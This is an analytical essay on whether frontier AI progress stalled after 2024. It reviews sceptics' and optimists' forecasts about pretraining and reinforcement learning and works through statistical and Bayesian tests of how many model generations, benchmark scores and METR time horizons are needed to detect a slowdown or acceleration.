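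The last row depends heavily on the starting point. Anyone who counted o1 as a leap would have been judging progress 11 months after its preview. Dubach, in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, summarises Marcus's view that the leaps up to GPT-4 were obvious without benchmarks, while the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was visible only with careful measurement. On ECI that step was about as large as the one before it, though the earlier score is very uncertain. Users had received much of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 gradually, through models such as o1 and o3, so they did not experience it as one leap.

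### Which replies held up?

Altman responded to the November 2024 reports by posting "There is no wall". Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* noted that he seemed to be denying the reports' implication, but not necessarily their individual claims. He was right about capability, but OpenAI's published losses are good evidence for what the reporters said about pretraining. He did not distinguish between capability and pretraining in his post.

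OpenAI's researchers replied more specifically that models could improve by spending longer on each answer. Lovely doubted that this would be affordable. OpenAI's graph for o1 showed accuracy rising steadily as the computing spent on an answer increased, but the compute axis was logarithmic and had no absolute values. Each equal gain therefore took many times more computing than the last. Lovely was right about the shape of the curve, but cost has not stopped frontier models from improving quickly.

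In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why the first gains might be large. Companies were still spending so little on RL for reasoning that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He expected them to scale this up quickly to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. Of the laboratories' replies, his has held up best, because later results support the cause he gave. His explanation also implied that the cheapest gains would not last.

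#### Claude 3.5 Opus

The most detailed denial came from Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, who wrote that Claude 3.5 Opus had scaled as it should and that Anthropic had used it to improve the "new" Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024.

Amodei then denied that any larger or more expensive model had been involved in training 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* took this as a rejection of the story about Opus, but it may not be a complete rejection. Amodei wrote that Sonnet had been trained 9 to 12 months earlier, or roughly between January and April 2024. Those dates fit the first version of 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, better than the October version that SemiAnalysis was describing.

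Anthropic's two versions had the same pretraining loss, so any improvement probably came from post-training, as SemiAnalysis said. But Anthropic could have improved the post-training without Opus, so the equal losses don't show that Opus was used. The claim that Opus scaled properly is also unconfirmed, since checking it would require Opus's loss and training compute.

#### A shortage of chips

Others replied that nobody had yet tried a large enough training run. Rohan Pandey, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Transformer, said building the data centres for a hundredfold step beyond GPT-4 would take time and people were dismissing pretraining too early. There was good evidence of a GPU shortage. Altman said OpenAI was "out of GPUs" when it launched GPT-4.5, and most paying customers had to wait a week for the model.

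This explanation has held up well for OpenAI, whose loss fell steeply in 2026, when it had much larger clusters. But it can't be the full explanation. xAI trained Grok 3 on 100,000 H100 chips, with many times the compute reportedly used for GPT-4, and Newport noted that the model did not significantly outperform its competitors. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force" a result with Grok and that good algorithms were harder to get than money. Anthropic's later results support him, since some of the models it used to advance the frontier in 2026 took surprisingly little compute.

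SemiAnalysis also compared the debate with the one about processors in the 2000s. Narayanan and Kapoor had used the same history to show that a trend can end without warning. SemiAnalysis pointed out that computers kept getting faster after clock speeds levelled off, because manufacturers put several cores on each chip. Both readings are correct, and the second resembles what happened in AI between 2023 and 2025, when RL improved models while OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed.

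### The optimists' record

Optimists made the opposite mistake about the same models. According to Understanding AI, when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, many people assumed that within a couple of years OpenAI would train a much larger and dramatically more capable model, probably called GPT-5. The Information reported that Altman told staff in May 2024 that he expected Orion to be significantly better than the last flagship model.

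Orion did not meet that expectation. GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o, but by less than o1 already had with RL. GPT-5 was much more capable than GPT-4, but it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. People who expected a leap by 2025 therefore saw an improvement of roughly the size they predicted, though they were wrong about what would cause it.

Amodei made a more careful forecast in November 2024. He said that scaling would probably continue, but that the only basis for expecting the next two years to resemble the last ten was inductive inference. Those two years have now passed, and capability grew faster than before. Scaling also continued, if the term includes RL, although Anthropic attributes much of the improvement in its recent models to better algorithms.

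Amodei's bolder forecast is unresolved. He wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that making it would take millions of chips. METR's tests of work that depends on judgement suggest that such AI had not arrived by November 2026.

The optimists predicted the overall direction of capability better than the sceptics did, but they were no better at predicting how individual models would perform. Both groups put too much weight on pretraining. The optimists were sure the next large run would bring progress, and when its results disappointed, many sceptics concluded that progress had ended.

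### Recurring errors

Several verdicts treated a gap between releases as a plateau. OpenAI took 33 months to go from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and every verdict in the table came sooner than that after the last clear leap. Marcus's argument of April 2024 would have applied equally well in July 2021, when GPT-3 was 13 months old and GPT-4 was 20 months away. A long wait means that progress per year is low for the time being, but it doesn't show what the next model will be like, particularly if developers are waiting for chips or changing methods.

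Another common error was to compare a full generation with an interim update. GPT-4 used far more compute than GPT-3, whereas GPT-4 Turbo was only an update to GPT-4. A half-number such as GPT-4.5 meant about a tenfold increase in compute, under the convention described in *GPT 4.5*. By Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, a tenfold increase that follows a hundredfold one should lower the loss by less than a third as much as the hundredfold increase did.

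Gains look small on a benchmark near its ceiling. A model that goes from 85% to 92.5% on a test like MMLU has halved its errors and roughly doubled its odds of answering correctly, but its score has risen only 7.5 points. The same improvement in the odds would take a model from 50% to about 69%. Marcus saw this problem and rightly looked for a second test, but he repeated his other error by again comparing the same interim update with a full generation.

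## How many generations are needed before a stall can be judged?

If the rate of AI progress halved, it would probably take one to three years of public capability scores to confirm it. Each leading company releases a whole-number version about once a year, so this would take one to three new versions. A developer can spot a problem with pretraining much sooner, after a single large run, if it can compare the result with an accurate forecast from small runs. Counting only hundredfold steps in compute leaves at most three models since GPT-3 to compare, which is too few for a useful test.

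### The argument from rare samples

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made a well-known version of the small-sample argument in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4 came out. In Sequoia Capital's *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on How Far Scaling Laws Will Extend*, he said that returns to scale were not diminishing, but that "you only get to sample it every couple of years" because building a supercomputer and training a model on it takes that long. He expected the next model to be cheaper and less fragile, though he could not say when it would arrive or exactly how good it would be.

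Scott was right that a gap between large models is weak evidence of a stall. But if the trend can't be checked for two years, optimists can't confirm during that time that it is continuing, either. Scott may have seen unreleased results, but he also had a stake in the answer. Slashdot's *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott Thinks LLM 'Scaling Laws' Will Hold Despite Criticism* quotes a report that he played a key role in a $13 billion deal between Microsoft and OpenAI.

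Lockwood (2026) argues in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* that progress doesn't have to wait for ever larger machines. Some of Anthropic's recent models support this, because they advanced the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Models like these arrive more often, but they mostly test whether methods are improving. They don't show what a run with a hundred times more compute would achieve, which was Scott's subject.

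The same argument applies to reinforcement learning (RL). The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* pointed out that most reasoning models showed only a first success with RL, not yet that it could keep producing gains. It said that time or a scaling law showing how well RL turns compute into capability could settle the question, and it expected the uncertainty to be mostly gone by 2028.

### A test with invented numbers

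Suppose each generation used to add b points to a capability score, and then the gain halves. The first new model falls b/2 short of the old trend, the second b and the third 1.5b. Individual models' scores also scatter around the trend, with a standard deviation of σ. A stall can be detected once the shortfall is large compared with σ.

A common standard is that a test should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time if nothing has changed, and should detect a real change 80% of the time. The best test gives later models more weight, because their expected shortfall is larger. If the old trend is known exactly, k new generations are enough when:

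√(1² + 2² + … + k²) ≥ 4.97σ/b

The 4.97 is 2 × (1.645 + 0.842). The numbers in brackets are the normal distribution's values for the 5% and 80% standards. Their sum is doubled because the shortfall grows by only half of b with each generation. If σ is 0.6b, the right-hand side is 2.98. Two generations give √5, or 2.24, which is too little, and three give √14, or 3.74, which is enough.

In reality, researchers have to estimate the old trend from a few earlier models. With four evenly spaced models, the error in predicting the fifth is:

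σ × √(1 + 1/4 + 2.5²/5) ≈ 1.58σ

The 1 under the root accounts for the fifth model's own scatter, and the other terms account for the uncertainty in the line. Researchers must also estimate σ from the same four models, which makes the test stricter still, so the fifth model's shortfall has to exceed about 4.6 times the estimated scatter to count as significant. Even if σ were as low as 0.3b, a halved gain would produce a shortfall of only 1.7σ, and the test would detect it about 18% of the time.

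| Earlier models used to fit the trend | Error in predicting the next model | Shortfall needed, as a multiple of the estimated scatter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4σ | No test possible |
| 3 | 1.8σ | 11.5 |
| 4 | 1.6σ | 4.6 |
| 6 | 1.4σ | 2.9 |
| 8 | 1.3σ | 2.5 |

The first row describes OpenAI's hundredfold steps in compute. A line through only two models, GPT-3 and GPT-4, fits both perfectly, so it doesn't show how far models normally scatter around the trend. Without knowing that, nobody can tell whether GPT-6 Astra is off the trend by more than chance.

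To count as a stall, a slowdown also has to last. After a one-off setback, later models stay the same distance below the old trend, but if the rate of progress has fallen, the gap keeps widening. Ruling out a setback therefore takes more models than showing that models have fallen below the trend. The next table gives the number of new generations needed in three situations. In the last column, the old trend is estimated from only the four earlier models, but the scatter is known.

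| Scatter (σ/b) | Old trend known exactly | Old trend known, one-off setback ruled out | Old trend fitted to four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 5 | 21 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 7 | Never |

"Never" is meant literally here, because new models do not improve the four old measurements. With that much scatter, the chance of detecting a halving never rises above about 59%, however many new models are released.

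### What real scores imply

The fit statistics in the Epoch AI analysis that found a speed-up in 2024 imply that, for real models, the scatter of record-setting scores around the trend (σ) is about 3 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each whole-number version of GPT, Claude and Gemini has gained about 17 points on average over the previous one, so σ/b is roughly 0.18.

If the old trend were known exactly, one new version would be enough to detect a halving of the rate of improvement. With only four earlier versions and an unknown scatter around the trend, it would take about three new versions, or three years at the current pace. After the first new version, the expected shortfall from the old trend would be 8.5 points, but it would have to be about 14 points to be statistically significant.

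Counting every record-setting model as a generation raises the number of generations needed but shortens the wait somewhat. Recent records have added only about 2 points each, and the scatter is 1.5 times that gain, so detecting a halving of the gain would take six new records even if the old trend were known. At one record every 41 days, six records take about eight months.

In a long series, releasing models twice as often shortens the wait to judge a stall by only about a fifth, because most of the evidence comes from how far the new trend has had time to diverge from the old one. Even that assumes the extra models are independent, but many share a base model.

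Time horizon estimates have more scatter. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The error had been about a factor of two in each direction, but it grew as models came close to completing all the tasks. At the current pace, a factor of two equals 3.6 months of progress. METR adds that errors are correlated between models, so comparisons between models are slightly more reliable than the individual values.

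Some of the scatter depends on a handful of tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, one or two extra successes in the range of task lengths that mattered in 2025 would have noticeably lengthened a model's horizon. A developer could also raise a model's score by training it on similar machine learning and cybersecurity problems.

People also tend to repeat the test whenever a model comes out. Testing 12 versions at the 5% level gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm if the results are independent. A single significant result is therefore weaker evidence if it comes after many tests.

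### How much should one weak model change a belief?

Bayes' rule offers another way to weigh a short record. It requires a starting belief but no fixed threshold. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a stall has begun, which is odds of 1 to 4. If a generation has a 60% chance of being weak during a stall and a 20% chance otherwise, each weak generation triples the odds.

| Starting belief in a stall | After one weak generation | After two | After three |
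|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 32% | 59% |
| 20% | 43% | 69% | 87% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% | 96% |

Someone who starts with a 20% probability of a stall should still think it less likely than not after one disappointing model, but should be fairly confident of a stall after three. Two people who start at 5% and 50% can reasonably disagree after seeing the same two disappointing models, because the first should now put the probability of a stall at 32% and the second at 90%.

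A strong generation is evidence against a stall. In this example, it has a 40% chance of occurring during a stall and an 80% chance otherwise, so it halves the odds of a stall. Two weak generations followed by a strong one would raise the probability of a stall from the starting 20% to 53%.

These results depend heavily on how often weak generations occur when there is no stall. Critics considered several models weak between 2023 and 2025, but capability kept rising. If weak generations occurred 40% of the time without a stall, each one would multiply the odds of a stall by only 1.5. Three in a row would then raise the probability of a stall from 20% to 46%, instead of to 87%.

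Dependence between models weakens the evidence further. If a late chip held back the first weak model and the second had to use the same hardware, the second is likely to be weak whether or not there is a stall. The chance might be perhaps 70% with a stall and 50% without one. The second weak model then multiplies the odds of a stall by only 1.4, and the probability of a stall after two weak models is 51% instead of 69%.

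The formula for the effective number of observations gives similar results. If models have a correlation of 0.5, three weak ones count as 1.5 independent ones, which gives a belief in a stall of about 57%. More weak models would raise the belief toward 69%, the value for two independent models, but not past it.

### Why an S-curve looks like an exponential

A technology can grow exponentially for years and then level off, following an S-curve. The usual formula is:

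y = L ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the midpoint, where growth starts to slow. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost identical to the exponential L·e^(r(t − t₀)). The percentage by which it falls below that exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. The gap is 1% at 1% of the ceiling and 10% at 10%, and it reaches 50% only at the midpoint.

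A factor of two is also the typical error in a model's time horizon, so researchers could not detect an S-curve from a single model until horizons were halfway to their ceiling. If horizons initially doubled every 3.6 months, they would go from 10% of the ceiling to 50% in about a year. Researchers could detect the curve earlier from several models, but only if they already knew the exponential to compare them with.

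The forum post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to METR's data: steady exponential growth, two kinds of growth that could be faster, and growth that levels off. All four predicted held-out results about equally well, but their forecasts were very different. The steady exponential reached a one-month time horizon in September 2028 on average and the fastest curve in November 2027, while the curve that levels off almost never reached it.

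The data did rule out growth slower than exponential, which one of the fitted curves could represent. But a steady slowdown has a different shape from an approaching ceiling, so this result is not evidence against a ceiling.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a plateau was about as well supported as continued growth. They fitted an S-curve to the 15 models in METR's data that were the best when released, the latest from November 2025. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, which had already passed. They did not present this as a forecast, and they accepted that data alone could not rule out either a plateau or continued growth.

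Ge and colleagues' S-curve fitted the data more closely than METR's exponential, but the comparison favours the S-curve. METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizons, while Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the horizons themselves and measured errors on that scale, so errors on the longest horizons dominate. They also tested the curve on the same models they had used to fit it, and acknowledged that the two fits were not directly comparable.

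The S-curve's forecast has since proved wrong. The curve levels off at twice its midpoint height, and the best horizons in June 2025 were under two hours, so it implied a ceiling of around four hours or less. By November 2026, public models had reached horizons of 27 hours.

The same paper offers a more flexible explanation, in which progress is the product of several S-curves. Pretraining brings rapid growth and starts to level off, and then reasoning does the same. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last curve passes its midpoint, although the growth rate falls along the way. From a fit to METR's data, they estimated the midpoint for base models as November 2024 and for reasoning as June 2026.

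METR saw no slowdown by November 2026, but that is only five months after the second midpoint. The explanation is also hard to refute, because anyone can attribute continued growth to another new method. It would be easier to test if its supporters said in advance what would count as a new method and how soon growth should slow without one.

### How soon have researchers spotted real changes?

Ho and colleagues ran simulations to test how quickly their statistical framework, on which ECI is based, would detect a sudden acceleration. In one example, they created 30 imaginary benchmarks and 600 imaginary models spread over ten years, and gave each model a random quarter of the benchmarks. They then estimated the models' abilities from the scores and looked for a bend in the trend. With moderate noise, they detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months.

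The time needed to detect an acceleration depends heavily on the number of benchmark scores and the noise in them. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

Ho and colleagues' method detected acceleration quickly but often raised false alarms. When they simulated progress with no acceleration, the method reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would be only 2.6 times as likely when one had occurred as when none had. Such an alarm would raise a 20% estimate of the chance of acceleration to about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag changes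 for further investigation.

Changes are also easier to detect in the simulations than in reality, because the simulations include 600 models over ten years, or five a month, with independent errors. Epoch AI's real analysis had 17 record-setting models in four years. When Ho and colleagues applied their method to real data, they found that progress became 1.95 times as fast in about April 2024, just short of the twofold threshold in their test. The test would therefore not have detected the biggest known change in the trend, even with more than a year of later data.

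METR's record shows the delay more realistically. Its first paper on time horizons, in March 2025, raised the possibility that growth had sped up in 2024. The revised data that *METR time horizons now 10x year* analysed came out in January 2026 and made the speed-up much clearer. If the speed-up began in April 2024, METR took about 11 months to suspect it, and the evidence took about 21 months to become strong.

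It is easier to show that a trend has changed than to say when. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* repeatedly removed a random fifth of METR's record-setting models and refitted two connected lines to the rest. Two lines usually fitted better than one. The median date for the bend was late April 2024, but in 5% of the samples it was January 2023 or earlier. The date affects the explanation, because a bend in early 2024 would have come months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

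A commenter on that post suggested starting with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a straight line and updating on the data. Epoch AI reported a Bayes factor of 5.7 for its own index, meaning that the scores were 5.7 times as likely with a bend as without one. With the commenter's odds, this gives a 59% probability of a bend. On this one index, four years of record-setting models and a near doubling in the rate of progress were enough to make a change likely, but far from certain. The estimated speed-up was also imprecise, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

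In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures. It fitted each curve to early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. This is a stricter test than checking how well a curve matches the data it was fitted to. On the three measures where progress sped up, several curves predicted about equally well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

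A bend can also come from the measuring scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used 26 models' results on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task was for AI, and compared that with how long it took people. Difficulty rose steadily with task length except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

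A model that improved steadily would appear to speed up as it passed through the easy stretch of the scale. The best models passed through most of that stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024, around the time the trend steepened, so the scale may have exaggerated the change or shifted its date. But horizons kept growing just as fast after the best models left that stretch, which the scale cannot explain. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

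### Predicting a large run from small ones

A developer doesn't have to wait several generations to judge a stall if it can predict one generation's results accurately enough from small runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's loss. In the dialogue *Will scaling work?*, the believer in scaling cites that forecast against the sceptic.

Scott described the same approach in his 2024 interview. He said that before Microsoft's first deal with OpenAI, OpenAI had forecasts of what larger models would do and experiments supporting them. By investing about a billion dollars, Microsoft would find out whether the next model matched its forecast, and according to Scott, GPT-3 did. This supports his optimism better than the argument from rare samples, because the forecast could have been wrong.

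The invented test shows how accurate the forecast has to be. Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law predicts a loss of about 1.80 for a model trained with a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, down from 1.92 for Chinchilla. If the improvement were only half as large, the loss would be about 1.86, or 0.06 above the forecast. By the test's standards, one run would be enough to detect that difference if the forecast's typical error were no more than about 0.024. Not every forecast is that accurate, since the refit of the law in *Chinchilla Scaling* predicts a loss of about 1.89 for the same model, 0.09 higher than the original fit.

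The developer would still need to find the cause. A software fault or poorly chosen data can also raise the loss, and a large run is too expensive to repeat just to check. Outsiders cannot make the comparison unless they know both the loss and the compute.

#### Loss is easier to predict than capability

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) looked for the point where predictability breaks down. It tested five families of small models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely the results on each question followed training compute.

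On one science benchmark, the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written, followed compute closely (with a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. That proportion fell to about 40% when the correct answer was compared only with the other choices on offer, and it fell further when answers were scored only as right or wrong.

This is because the score also depends on the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 20% and a wrong answer 25%. A larger model might raise these to 35% and 40%. The larger model is much better at predicting the correct answer, but it still gets the question wrong. To forecast its score, a developer would also have to predict how the probability of every wrong answer changes.

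Long tasks have a similar problem. If a task has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task about 0.5% of the time. At 98% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 61% of the time. A smooth improvement in the model can therefore look like no progress followed by a sudden leap.

Average scores over many questions are easier to predict than scores on individual questions. The models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested had at most 13 billion parameters, so frontier models may behave differently. Zhang and colleagues found that the best scores after post-training rose consistently with pretraining compute, while base models trained with more compute sometimes scored lower than those trained with less. A developer may therefore be able to predict roughly how well a model will score after good post-training, even if the base model's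 scores are erratic.

#### A scaling law covers only the methods used to fit it

Developers can use small runs to predict the results of scaling up the same method, but not to foresee a new one. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss accurately, but it could not have calculated from the loss curve how much reinforcement learning would later improve its models.

Zhang and colleagues note that a new training recipe could raise the best attainable scores without more compute. Researchers would learn of the change only after it had happened, when too many new models scored above the predicted limit. In a real example from Ho and colleagues, a straight line fitted to capability scores up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, because reasoning models were about to arrive.

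A large run that misses its predicted loss is therefore good evidence of a problem with pretraining, but it is not enough to establish a stall in capability. A run that matches its predicted loss also doesn't guarantee that capability will keep improving at the same rate, because earlier improvements may have come mainly from post-training, and those gains could run out.

### Claims of acceleration

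Claims that progress has sped up are based on the same few models. In the invented test, an increase in the gain from b to 1.5b is exactly as hard to detect as a fall from b to b/2. A doubling to 2b is easier to detect, because the gap from the old trend grows by b with each new model instead of b/2. If the old trend is known exactly, a doubling takes one, two and three generations to detect when σ/b is 0.3, 0.6 and 1, while a halving takes two, three and four. Researchers are therefore likely to notice a doubling sooner than a halving, even if both are equally common.

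An acceleration also has to last. After a one-off jump, later models stay the same distance above the old trend, whereas with a faster rate of progress they pull further above it. Claude Mythos Preview's large gain in April 2026 could have been either, so the models that followed are needed to tell which it was.

From Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's index, AECI, rose about 3.8 points more than its old rate implied, widening the gap between its scores and the old trend. A lasting acceleration would also widen this gap, but two models alone can't rule out chance. If AECI has the same scatter as Epoch AI's index, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled is stronger evidence because it is based on more models and on internal records.

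The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 is much too large to be scatter. It is less clear whether the faster rate will last, since the fall took place over only nine months and may reflect a backlog of research.
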